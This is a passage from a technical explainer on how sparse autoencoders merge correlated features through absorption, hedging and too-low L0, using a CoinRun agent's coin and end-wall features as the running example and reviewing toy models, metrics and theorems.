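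The table below shows both cases, assuming full absorption, features of strength 1 and unit-length decoder directions. Each label is what a researcher would probably choose after looking at the inputs that activate that latent.

| Co-occurrence | In the activation | Latent that fires | It writes | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy only with cause | coin alone | cause latent, at 1 | coin | "coin" |
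| Proxy only with cause | coin and wall | proxy latent, at √2 | coin + wall | "end wall" |
| Cause only with proxy | wall alone | proxy latent, at 1 | wall | "end wall" |
| Cause only with proxy | coin and wall | cause latent, at √2 | coin + wall | "coin" |

The label of a merged latent describes what makes it fire but omits one of the two features it writes. When the proxy occurs only with the cause, the latent labelled "end wall" fires on every activation with a wall and on no others. It is a perfect wall detector, but it also writes the coin feature whenever it fires. When the cause occurs only with the proxy, the "coin" latent detects coins perfectly but also writes the wall feature. If switching off either latent changes the agent's behaviour, a researcher relying on its label may attribute the change to the wrong feature.

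The more often the cause occurs with the proxy, the smaller the share of its occurrences on which the cause latent fires. Suppose every end wall has a coin, and 95% of coins lie at an end wall. The "coin" latent then fires on only 5% of coins. The SAE represents the rest through the "end wall" latent. A researcher who searched for the coin latent by label would find one that rarely fires, and might conclude that the agent hardly represents coins.

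The proof excludes activations that contain the child alone, but these could appear in new data. With the encoder from the proof, a wall without a coin activates the "end wall" latent, which adds the coin feature to the reconstruction even though there is no coin. Including a few such activations in the training data weakens absorption but doesn't always prevent it.

Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for absorption in an SAE's weights, because absorption makes a latent's encoder and decoder directions differ. At full absorption, their cosine similarity is 0.71 for both the parent and the child latent. But Nanda's replication found a median similarity of only 0.5 in an ordinary SAE, so a mismatch of this size is weak evidence by itself. Chanin and colleagues also caution that a mismatch can have other causes.

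Looking for latents that fire together doesn't work well either. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers often treat one latent as the child of another if it fires only when the other does. This can pair latents that have nothing in common. One latent fired mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", but it was also weakly active on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for those words was counted as its child. Another latent fired on 20% of all words and word fragments without any clear meaning, and so appeared to be the parent of many unrelated latents. The method also misses absorbed pairs, because their latents don't fire together.

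### "Short" and the letter S

Spelling is a convenient test for language models because the correct answer is known for every word. Chanin and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for it. Each prompt gave a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word, and Gemma did this well.

For each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe, a classifier based on one direction in the model's activations, and looked for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Usually one or two latents were clearly more similar than the rest, but none of the SAEs matched the probes at recognising first letters. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while in SAEs with a high L0 they missed fewer words but also fired on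 words that didn't start with the letter.

Latent 6510, in an SAE trained on layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, appeared to detect words starting with S. It fired on most S words in a sample prompt but not on "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fired instead.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 did on other S words, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. In the toy model, the absorbed feature made up half of the child latent's output and was easy to see. Here it was a small part of the decoder direction, and someone scanning a list of similarities could easily have missed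 it.

To test whether the model used this small part, the researchers ablated each latent on the word "short" and measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. They added the SAE error term back so that imperfect reconstruction would not affect the output. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6. No other latent had an effect close to 0.5.

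This result has two possible explanations. The model could be using the "starts with S" direction that latent 1085 writes, or it could be identifying the word "short" from the latent's output and retrieving its spelling. To distinguish between them, the researchers removed the probe's "starts with S" direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, which no longer had a significant effect. So latent 1085 had influenced the spelling through that direction, and the rest of what it writes about "short" contributed little.

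This projection test is the most useful part of the experiment for studying proxies and causes, because it separates two features within one latent. But it depends on a good probe. Many words start with S, so a probe trained on all of them should depend very little on what is peculiar to "short". A proxy that accompanies most occurrences of its cause is harder to exclude. Because the proxy occurs only with the cause, its presence always predicts the cause, so a probe trained to detect the cause could learn a mixture of both directions. Removing that mixture would also remove part of the proxy, and the test would no longer distinguish the proxy from the cause.

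In another experiment, researchers switched off the latent for a word's first letter and switched on the latent for another letter, to see whether the model would give the new letter. With the best SAEs for layers 7 to 9 this often worked, but the averages hid large differences between words. For some words the model's answer switched completely, while for others it did not change at all. Absorption would explain the unaffected words, because switching off a letter latent does nothing on a word where it was already inactive.

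### The absorption rate

To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate and calculated it for each letter in four steps.

1. Find the letter's main latents. Start with the single latent that best predicts the letter, and add others as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines how often a detector is right when it fires with how many cases it catches.) This step allows for harmless splits, such as capital and lower-case L.
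2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents stay silent.
3. Estimate how much ablating each active latent would affect the model's spelling of those words.
4. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting the data, but they report that other values would also have worked, such as anything between 0.5 and 3.0 for the lead over the next latent.

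The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained themselves on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, with either an L1 penalty or TopK. The absorption rate varied widely between letters and showed no clear pattern across layers. It was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0.

Both trends fit the theory. A wider SAE has more latents for individual words, and each of these can absorb the word's first letter. This may also be why the exceptions look arbitrary, since a letter can be absorbed only if the word has its own latent. An SAE with a lower L0 has fewer active latents for each word, so it gains more by combining them.

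The rate is probably an underestimate. It leaves out partial absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive, and it also leaves out cases where several latents absorb the feature together. The metric doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by about layer 18 the model has copied the first letter from the word to the position where it will give its answer, so ablating latents at the word has little effect.

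### SAEBench's revised measure

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs, replaced the ablation with a calculation that works at every layer. For each word that the probe classifies correctly, it compares how much of the probe's direction different latents write. Let M be the amount from the letter's main latents and A the amount from other latents that write a positive amount. If M falls short of the amount in the model's own activation, the word's score is

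absorption score = A / (A + M)

and otherwise it is 0. The final score is the average over all these words.

The two measures differ on partial absorption. In the toy model, with both features at strength 1, the parent latent contributed 0.22 of feature 0 and the child latent about 0.78. Under the original rate, this would not count as absorption because the parent latent fired, but SAEBench's formula gives a score of 0.78.

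The revised measure no longer tests whether the model uses what the absorbing latents write. It may also overstate absorption, because the default settings have no minimum similarity to the probe and no limit on the number of absorbing latents. Any active latent that overlaps slightly with the probe's direction adds to A, even if it has nothing to do with spelling.

*AdaptiveK* (2025) describes a mean absorption fraction, which averages the scores for individual words, and a stricter full absorption rate, which counts only words where the main latents are inactive and a single other latent takes over. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), that latent must account for at least 40% of the probe's direction in the activation. That paper also extends the test from first letters to families of concepts, which are closer to the features that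 safety researchers care about.

Karvonen and colleagues applied their measure to more than 200 SAEs of seven types, each with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The main results, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, matched the earlier trends. Absorption increased with width in every type, though only slightly in nested SAEs, which are designed partly to prevent it. A higher L0 reduced absorption. SAEs with the ordinary L1 penalty had the most absorption.

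Other scores often improved in the settings that increased absorption. Wider SAEs reconstructed their inputs better, and a language model could describe their latents more easily. A lower L0 also often made latents easier for people to interpret. A researcher who chose an SAE by how well its latents could be described might therefore end up with more merged latents.

The precision of the absorption scores is unclear. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of SAEBench's measures and found serious faults in two, but left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure and isn't a general measure of quality. Karvonen and colleagues found that the results for Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, followed a different pattern. They suspect that small models represent spelling less well, in which case a poor score may reflect the model as much as the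 SAE.

### Another meaning of absorption

Results on "absorption" are not always comparable, because some researchers use the word differently. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for cases where an SAE represents several child features by their shared parent direction and loses the differences between them. For example, an SAE might use a single "fruit" latent for a text about apples and pears.

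In their model, each child's direction is v + αr, where v is the parent direction, r is specific to the child, and α sets how much the children differ. The parent direction v and the children's specific directions r all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The SAE pays λ for each active latent. If k children are present, k child latents cost λk and reconstruct the activation exactly. A single parent latent costs only λ but leaves an error of α²k. The parent latent alone is cheaper if

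λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For two children and α = 0.5, λ has to be above 0.5. With only one child present, the parent latent never gives a lower loss, because one child latent has the same sparsity penalty and leaves no reconstruction error.

The child latents in this model contain the parent direction v, just as the "short" latent contains "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues would call this absorption, but Zhang and colleagues treat it as the alternative to absorption, so the two papers use the word for nearly opposite outcomes.

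Zhang and colleagues found that in 12 of 16 synthetic settings, trained TopK SAEs switched to the parent direction about where the formula predicts. They also found related patterns among families of nouns in SAEs for Pythia-160M. These results show when an SAE may stop distinguishing the members of a family, but not how often a parent latent fails to fire when it should, which is the failure that can hide a cause behind its proxy.

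## Proxy and cause sometimes apart

A proxy and its cause rarely occur together every time. A few levels might have an end wall but no coin beside it, and activations from those levels would contain p without c. A latent that writes both features reconstructs these activations badly, so training on them favors separate latents for p and c. But the exceptions have to be fairly common to have this effect, and they may not help at all if the SAE has more latents than it needs.

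### Apart 5% of the time

Chanin and colleagues tested this in their four-feature toy model, where feature 0 corresponds to the cause and feature 1 to the proxy. They let the proxy occur without the cause 5% of the time and kept all feature strengths at exactly 1. If the SAE had separated the features, each latent would have fired at 1 whenever its feature was present. Instead, when both were present, the cause latent fired at 0.67 and the proxy latent at 1.05. When only the proxy was present, its latent fired at 0.95.

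A single number explains all three activations. Suppose the proxy latent's decoder direction leans from p towards c:

d = (p + δc)/√(1 + δ²)

δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). To rebuild c + p exactly, the proxy latent must fire at √(1 + δ²) and the cause latent at 1 − δ. For p alone, the proxy latent's best activation is 1/√(1 + δ²). With δ = 0.33, these activations are 1.05, 0.67 and 0.95, and the proxy latent adds a third as much of the cause as of the proxy.

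The cause latent still fires when the proxy is present, so this is another case of partial absorption, which the absorption rate doesn't count. Chanin and colleagues outline a looser version that would count a word as absorbed if the main latents supply less than a chosen share of the probe's direction. But they consider the strict version better for judging whether a latent works as a classifier. By that standard the coin latent works, because it still fires on every coin even though it drops to 0.67 beside a wall. The error is in the wall latent, which writes 0.90 of the wall and 0.30 of a coin when a wall appears without a coin.

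The run in which the cause varied in strength had a milder form of the same problem. The cause latent could add whatever amount of the cause the proxy latent left out, but it couldn't remove a surplus, because activations are never negative. The extreme case is a proxy that appears without its cause, because then any amount of the cause that the proxy latent adds to the reconstruction is surplus.

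*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* describes two earlier runs with the same 5%, which differ in the weight of the sparsity penalty.

| Run | Cause latent, both present | Proxy latent, both present | Proxy latent, proxy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | 0.67 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Earlier run, penalty 0.005 | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Earlier run, penalty 0.02 | 0 | 1.40 | 0.70 |

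Quadrupling the penalty turned partial absorption into full absorption. When the proxy then appeared without the cause, the autoencoder reconstructed half of the proxy and half of the cause.

In the run with the higher penalty, the proxy latent's encoder direction contained some of the cause, which doesn't happen in ordinary absorption. The post mentions this puzzle without explaining it, but the activations in the table explain it. Above its threshold, an encoder is linear, so adding the cause c to an input that already contains the proxy changes the proxy latent's activation by exactly e · c, where e is the latent's encoder direction. The activation rose from 0.70 to 1.40, so e · c must be 0.70. With the lower penalty, it only has to be 0.14.

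### How much merging lowers the loss

The proof that absorption lowers the loss excludes inputs with the proxy alone. The calculation below, which does not come from Chanin and colleagues, includes those inputs. Let q be the frequency of inputs with both features and b the frequency of inputs with only the proxy. Suppose the cause latent's decoder direction stays at c, the proxy latent leans by δ, and the encoder always finds the activations with the lowest loss.

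- **Both present.** The total activation falls from 2 to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). For small δ this is a drop of about δ − δ²/2, so the sparsity penalty falls by roughly λqδ.
- **Proxy alone.** The proxy latent can't write p without some c. The squared error it leaves is δ²/(1 + δ²), which adds about bδ² to the loss.

The gain grows in proportion to δ and the cost with its square, so with an L1 penalty a small tilt always lowers the loss. The best tilt is where λq(1 − δ) = 2bδ, which gives

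δ ≈ λq/(λq + 2b)

The table shows the result for λ = 0.1. The last column gives the exact minimum of the loss, computed numerically with shrinkage included.

| Lone proxies per joint input (b/q) | δ from the formula | δ at the exact minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The formula is accurate for small tilts but greatly underestimates the tilt at b/q = 0.05. The error on a lone proxy grows more slowly than δ² and never exceeds half the proxy's squared strength, so once the tilt is large, this error does little to limit it. Complete merging has a lower loss than complete separation whenever b/q is below about 1.2λ, which is 12% here. Keeping the tilt under 0.1 takes far more exceptions, about 45 lone proxies for every 100 joint inputs, or 4.5 if λ were 0.01.

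The formula doesn't include how often the cause appears alone. Only walls without coins purify the wall latent, so coins in the middle of a level don't help, however many there are. By the same reasoning, coins without walls keep the coin latent from taking on part of the wall, so researchers who add separated examples need to know which latent they want to purify.

None of this applies directly to TopK SAEs, which have no penalty on total activation. A partial tilt also doesn't reduce the number of active latents, because both latents still fire. Tilting helps only when the limit on active latents would otherwise leave out one of the two features.

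### Training can merge more than the loss favours

Real SAEs may not reach the minimum that this calculation describes. If 5% of the proxy's occurrences are without the cause, b/q is about 0.053. With λ set to the penalties of the two earlier runs, the formula predicts tilts of about 0.05 and 0.16, but the activations imply tilts of about 0.39 and 1. The SAE with the higher penalty merged the features completely, even though separating them would have given a lower loss.

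The stated penalty is probably about right, and training settled on a solution that was not the best one. A λ of 0.2, ten times the stated value, would reproduce both tilts, and the effective λ could have been that large if the training code scaled the loss differently. But at that λ, shrinkage would lower the cause latent's activation on the cause alone to 0.90, and in the actual run it was 0.98.

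One plausible explanation is that the SAE learns the direction c + p early on, because joint inputs are 19 times as common as lone proxies. Once the cause latent is inactive on joint inputs, it gets no training signal from them. Moving the proxy latent back towards p would then raise the loss, because part of the cause would be left unreconstructed on 95% of the proxy's occurrences. This fits the fully merged run but doesn't explain the other one, where the cause latent was still firing.

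Mixtures also persisted in another toy model after the original incentive for them was gone. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a Batch TopK SAE on data with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. They raised L0 from 2 to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, then trained for another 5,000, but many latents were still wrong at the end. When they instead lowered L0 from 20 to 11, the SAE learned the correct features. They suspect that the early mixtures were a local minimum, from which small changes can't lower the loss.

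Partial absorption is hard to recognise in a language model because nobody knows the model's true features. A reader of *Broken Latents* who had catalogued latents that fire together in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B described a possible example. Some latents represented days of the week, and another fired depending on whether the word had a space in front of it. When this latent and a day latent fired together, each had roughly half the day latent's activation when it fired alone. This might be partial absorption, but it could equally be some other way of sharing a direction.

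### Merely correlated features

SAEs can learn correlated features separately. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with two latents on two perpendicular features. The first occurred in 25% of inputs. The second occurred in 20% of the inputs that contained the first and in 10% of the rest. With an L1 coefficient of 0.001, the SAE recovered both features perfectly. It did so again when they swapped the 20% and 10%, which made the features negatively correlated. They ran these tests to show that correlation had caused problems in their other experiments only because those SAEs had too few latents.

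This result is compatible with the merging in the 5% runs. Both features were present in 5% of inputs and the second feature was alone in 7.5%, so b/q was 1.5, almost 30 times as high as in the 5% runs. The formula gives a tilt of about 0.0003, far too small to see in a plot. The experiment shows that an SAE can separate features that often occur apart, but it's weak evidence about a proxy that nearly always accompanies its cause.

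Chanin and Garriga-Alonso obtained similar results with more features. In one toy model, five features each occurred in 40% of inputs, and one of them was positively correlated with the other four. A second model had 50 features with random correlations. In both cases, SAEs with one latent per feature learned the true features when their L0 matched the average number of features per input.

The correlation between two features is a poor guide to whether an SAE will merge them. In the 5% run, assuming the usual firing rates of 25% for the cause and 5% for the proxy, the correlation coefficient would be only about 0.37, because the cause usually occurs without the proxy. But the proxy almost never occurs without the cause, which is what matters for the proxy latent. In *Feature Hedging*'s example, the coefficient was 0.13.

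In larger synthetic datasets, correlations between features harm SAEs somewhat, but other problems harm them more. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) increased the scale of random correlations in steps from 0 to 0.25 and trained SAEs with an L0 of 25. As correlation increased, reconstruction improved in every type of SAE except nested ones, where many latents had died. But latents detected features less well, as measured by F1, and another measure of recovery gave mixed results. These effects were milder than those of increasing superposition. The paper suggests that superposition and the hierarchies already in the data probably overshadowed the effects of correlation.

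### What the theorems require

Mathematical guarantees differ widely in how much co-occurrence they allow. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two SAEs trained separately on the same data will learn nearly the same latents and activations under certain conditions, one of which is that no two latents always fire together. Any positive rate of separate firing meets this condition. The guarantee becomes exact only as the reconstruction error goes to zero, and the training loss has no L1 penalty. The tilt formula agrees in this limit, because δ goes to zero with λ as long as b is not zero.

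But the theorem is about agreement between training runs. If both SAEs merge the cause with the proxy in the same way, they agree perfectly even though both are wrong.

The tilt calculation also assumes that the encoder finds the best activations, and Nelson and colleagues doubt that an ordinary encoder can. It can for a single cause and proxy, but their synthetic data had 4,096 features. They trained several SAEs that allowed negative activations and compared which latents were active in each pair of runs. The overlap (latents active in both runs as a share of those active in either) was 0.49. It rose to 0.91 when they kept the decoder directions but computed the activations with a slower search algorithm. An SAE with a five-step encoder and an extra term to keep its decoder directions distinct reached 0.997. But a better encoder doesn't always make the latents more consistent in a real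 model. On activations from Pythia-160M, adding the five-step encoder lowered the reconstruction error but reduced the overlap from 0.53 to 0.38.

The condition in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* is much stricter. For any two features, the share of the first one's occurrences that also contain the second must be well below 1/√n, where n is the number of features in the dataset. For 256 features, that threshold is about 6%. In an experiment with 256 features packed into 48 dimensions, the recovery rate dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached the threshold.

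SAEs can still recover two features that overlap by more than 6%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the experiment used the paper's own training algorithm on features that were not perpendicular. In *Feature Hedging*'s two-feature model, the SAE recovered both features even though the first was present in 40% of the second's occurrences. The theorem offers no guarantee for a proxy that accompanies its cause 95% of the time.

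### Spare latents

Separate occurrences of the cause and the proxy prevent the SAE from merging them only if it has to represent the proxy with the same latent whether or not the cause is present. With a spare latent, the SAE can keep one latent for c alone and another for p alone, and add a third along (c + p)/√2 that fires only when both are present. Each joint input then has a total activation of √2 instead of 2, and the loss doesn't increase when the proxy occurs alone, because its own latent reconstructs it exactly.

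*Broken Latents* shows this with uncorrelated features. The toy model had four perpendicular features of strength 1, each present independently in 20% of inputs, and the SAE had eight latents. Ideally, four latents would have learned one feature each and the other four would have died. Instead, only two died, one was a duplicate, and one represented features 0 and 1 together. When both features were present, the combination latent fired and their individual latents did not.

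Training gave the SAE little incentive to learn a combination latent, because any two of the features occur together in only 4% of inputs. One such latent lowers the average L1 from 0.80 to about 0.78, or by 3%. The SAE learned only one combination, although there were six possible pairs and four spare latents, so it could have lowered L1 further. If a cause and its proxy occurred together in more than 4% of inputs, the average reduction would be proportionally larger.

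An SAE whose encoder and decoder had to share the same directions learned one latent per feature on the same data, as hoped, and had four dead latents. In such an SAE, a latent that writes c also responds to c, so it can't easily turn off when a combination latent activates.

Combination latents are harder to notice than partial absorption. Suppose an SAE has pure latents for the coin and the wall, plus a third for the two together. A researcher who searched the decoder directions for c and p would find both and might conclude that the SAE had separated them. But on ordinary levels, where the coin is beside the wall, only the merged latent would fire, and those are the levels where the researcher wants to know which feature the agent uses.

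It is uncertain how often SAEs have spare latents in this sense. *Broken Latents* considers it unlikely that an SAE for a large language model could have more latents than the model has features, but conceivable for smaller models, such as those that play games. A CoinRun agent would be one of these. Even in a language model, an SAE without spare latents can lower its loss by giving a latent to a common combination and leaving a rare feature without one, as Till's example showed.

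## Too few latents, or too few active at once

An SAE with too few latents may merge a cause and its proxy to lower the reconstruction error, whereas one with spare latents can merge them to lower the sparsity penalty. Suppose an SAE has a latent for the coin but none for the end wall, so its reconstruction leaves out the wall. If the coin latent also reconstructs part of the wall, the error falls whenever the two appear together.

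Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging in their paper *Feature Hedging*. They expect it to affect most SAEs for language models, because these models almost certainly have more features than any SAE has latents, and nearly every feature is correlated with others.

### One latent for two features

Chanin and colleagues reused the two features from their two-latent experiment, each with strength 1, but gave the SAE only one latent. The first feature, present in 25% of inputs, stands for the coin, and the second stands for the wall. The researchers varied how often the wall occurred with and without the coin. Ideally, the latent would represent only the coin.

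| Relationship | Wall when coin is present | Wall when coin is absent | Wall in the coin latent | Stronger L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | none | not needed |
| Wall only with coin | 20% | 0% | positive, about a quarter as much as coin | doesn't help |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | positive | can help |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | negative | doesn't help |

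The shared offset b explains the signs. When the latent is silent, the SAE writes only b, so b should contain the average amount of wall in inputs without a coin. When the latent fires, it should add whatever makes the total right for inputs with a coin. If it fires equally strongly on every coin and on nothing else, the best amount of wall for it to write is

P(wall | coin) − P(wall | no coin)

This comes to 0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 in the four cases. The negative value makes sense because b adds more wall than inputs with a coin contain on average. In the independent case, b did learn the wall at a strength of 0.2, equal to the wall's frequency.

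In the one-way case, the latent's output contained slightly more of the wall feature than this estimate. Its encoder also contained some of the wall feature, so the latent could fire more strongly when both features were present.

The researchers also plotted the loss for the one-way case, using an SAE whose single latent had the same encoder and decoder direction. The position of the minimum is easy to work out. Let a be the frequency of the cause alone and q the frequency of both together, and let the latent tilt from c towards p by an angle θ. Without an offset or a sparsity penalty, the error is lowest when a cos²θ + q(cos θ + sin θ)² is highest, which gives

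tan 2θ = 2q/a

With a = 0.3 and q = 0.1, one of the plotted settings, the latent's output contains 0.30 times as much of the proxy as of the cause. With a = 0.1 and q = 0.3, it contains 0.85 times as much. If the cause never occurs alone, θ is 45 degrees and the latent is an equal mixture of the two, (c + p)/√2.

Lowering λ shrinks the tilt in absorption, as long as the proxy sometimes occurs alone. But it would not reduce hedging, because λ doesn't appear in the formula for hedging. Raising λ doesn't help in the one-way case either, since Chanin and colleagues found the minimum in the same place with an L1 coefficient of 0.1 as with none.

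### When a stronger L1 penalty helps

If the coin latent's encoder contains some of the wall feature, the latent may also fire on walls without coins, and each extra firing adds to the sparsity penalty. A strong enough penalty can therefore discourage hedging between positively correlated features if the correlation is weak enough. In the experiment, hedging was visible with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not with 0.1.

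This doesn't work if walls occur only with coins, because there are no lone walls to cause extra firings. It doesn't work for negatively correlated features either, because a negative wall component in the encoder never makes the latent fire more often. Chanin and colleagues added the exception for positive correlation in an April 2025 update to the blog post that preceded the paper.

Hedging disappeared completely, which is slightly puzzling. The penalty discourages wall in the encoder, but the decoder can include some wall without causing extra firings. By the estimate above, about 0.1 should have remained in the decoder. That amount may have been too small to count as hedging, or training may not have reached the best solution.

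Dorrell reached similar conclusions by working out which features an optimal SAE can leave in its reconstruction error. The SAE can leave out a feature that varies widely while the existing latents are inactive. But if an SAE has a "dog" latent and none for "labrador", the "dog" latent has to include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. A higher λ loosens the conditions for leaving a feature out.

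### Which feature goes without a latent

Earlier experiments in *Broken Latents* showed the same mixing in a slightly larger SAE, with five latents for 20 perpendicular features that differed in frequency and strength. Leaving out a feature adds its frequency times its squared strength to the error, so the SAE should keep the five features with the highest product. When the features were independent, it learned exactly those five.

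The researchers then made feature 12 occur whenever feature 5 or feature 7 did. Feature 12 contributed too little to the error to get its own latent, so the latents for features 5 and 7 each included part of it. Each also included a negative amount of the other's feature, probably to keep the SAE from adding too much of feature 12 when both fired. This SAE used the same directions in its encoder and decoder, which had prevented combination latents when there were spare latents but did not prevent mixing when there were too few.

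In another run, feature 6, the most important for reconstruction, always accompanied features 5 and 7. The SAE spread these three features over two latents and used the spare latent to represent feature 3.

An SAE gives latents to features that are frequent and strong in the activations, whether or not they matter for the model's behaviour. If the model represents the proxy strongly and the cause weakly, the cause may not get a latent. A researcher would then find only a proxy latent with a small amount of the cause in it.

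### How hedging differs from absorption

Hedging and absorption can both put the cause and the proxy into one latent, but changing the autoencoder's width affects them in opposite ways. This table adapts a comparison by Chanin and colleagues and assumes that the proxy occurs only with the cause.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | sparsity penalty or limit on active latents | reconstruction error |
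| Latents available | one for each feature | one for only one of the features |
| Relationship needed | one feature occurs only with the other | any correlation, positive or negative |
| In a wider SAE | gets worse | gets better |
| Encoder | cause latent contains a negative amount of the proxy | cause latent contains some of the proxy |
| Decoder | proxy latent contains some of the cause, while the cause latent is pure | cause latent contains some of the proxy |

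A narrower SAE would reduce absorption but increase hedging. Nested SAEs face the same trade-off, because their inner levels are in effect narrow SAEs.

### Hedging in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding latents to existing SAEs. If an old latent contains part of a missing feature, it should lose that part when a new latent learns the feature.

They trained each SAE on 250 million tokens (words or word fragments), made a copy with 64 extra latents, and trained both versions on another 250 million tokens. For each original latent, they took the difference between its decoder directions in the two versions. They measured how much of this difference lay in the space spanned by the 64 new decoder directions, and subtracted the amount that lay in the space spanned by 64 random directions. The average over all the original latents is the hedging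 degree. A value above zero means the original latents changed along the new directions more than they would by chance.

The researchers used decoder directions to rule out absorption. When a new latent absorbs part of an older, more general one, the older latent's encoder changes but its decoder does not.

In tests of SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree was above zero in every SAE and far higher in narrow ones, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. Batch TopK SAEs had more hedging than those with an L1 penalty, perhaps because the penalty suppresses some mixing of positively correlated features. The choice of layer made little difference. A very low L0 increased hedging in Batch TopK SAEs, though much less than a narrow width did.

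The trend with width is partly built into the measure. Adding 64 latents to an SAE with 128 increases its size by half, but adding them to one with 65,536 increases it by about a thousandth. In the wide SAE, most old latents are probably unrelated to any of the new ones, which lowers the average even if individual latents are just as mixed as in the small one.

Random directions are also a weak control. A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both the new latents and the changes in the old ones would tend to follow the high-variance directions even without hedging. A value above zero therefore suggests hedging but doesn't prove it.

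In one example, the researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and it came to fire on links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. This fits the one-way case, since "rel" also appears in links to other kinds of files. The "rel" latent had apparently contained some of the CSS feature before the new latent was added.

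### Too few active latents

An SAE can also have enough latents but be unable to use enough of them at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, ICML 2026) shows that this leads to the same kind of mixing.

In the researchers' five-feature model, feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other features, which were uncorrelated with one another. The SAE had learned all five correctly with an L0 of 2, which matched the average number of features active per input. The researchers then lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, so any mixing had to come from the training. The latents for features 1 to 4 each took in some of feature 0, but none of one another's features. When the researchers made the correlations negative, the same latents took in a negative amount of feature 0. Stronger correlations and a lower L0 both increased the mixing, and there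 was none at zero correlation. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents barely resembled the features.

In the model with 50 features, setting L0 to 5 instead of the correct 11 caused mixing in every latent, and the latents for the most frequent features were particularly bad. Setting L0 too high, at 18, also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct.

Both shortages can occur together. When the SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 features, its latents were cleanest at an L0 close to 7.6, the average number of the 25 most frequent features in an input. Even then, the latents contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own.

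Many SAEs may have too low an L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B need an L0 of about 200 to 250, based partly on how much the decoder directions overlap. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

### Why the correct dictionary is not a minimum

An SAE's dictionary is its set of decoder directions, and a correct dictionary has one latent for each true feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two theorems about SAEs with such a dictionary when too few latents can be active at once. Both theorems assume perpendicular features, shared encoder and decoder directions, and no offsets.

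The first theorem covers two features and two latents when only one latent can fire at a time. If the features sometimes occur together, the correct dictionary does not have the lowest expected error. In the worked example, the cause occurs alone in 40% of inputs, both features occur in another 40%, and neither occurs in the rest. The correct dictionary has an average error of 0.4, because it leaves out the proxy whenever both are present. If the cause latent instead points along 0.6c + 0.4p, the error falls to about 0.15.

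The example keeps the second latent fixed on the proxy, although the proxy never occurs alone. If that latent could move too, the SAE could reach zero error with one latent along c and another along (c + p)/√2. The first would fire when the cause occurs alone and the second when both occur. So the best solution in this example contains a fully merged latent.

The second theorem covers any number of features and a TopK SAE with any k. It applies if latent i sometimes fires on an input that also contains feature j, but the limit of k active latents keeps latent j from firing. The correct dictionary is then not even a local minimum, because a small change to it can lower the error.

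Tilting latent i towards feature j by a small amount ε lets it supply some of the missing feature on the inputs just described, so the error there falls in proportion to ε. On other inputs, the tilt adds an error that grows only with ε². For a small enough ε, the total error therefore falls, so training would move the SAE away from the correct dictionary even if it started there.

This condition holds whenever some input has more than k features. In an ordinary TopK SAE, this can happen even if k equals the average number of features per input. Batch TopK can use more latents on inputs with more features, which may be why it learned the correct features at the average L0 in the experiments.

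The theorem also doesn't match the experiments exactly. It requires only that features occur together, not that they are correlated, yet no mixing appeared at zero correlation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say it also explains the negative mixing, but in their formula the gain depends on the product of two positive strengths, so only a positive tilt can lower the error.

The missing offset probably accounts for both differences. An offset can supply the average amount of an excluded feature, so latents have to correct only for departures from that average. These departures can be positive or negative and should disappear when features are independent.

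### Better reconstruction, worse features

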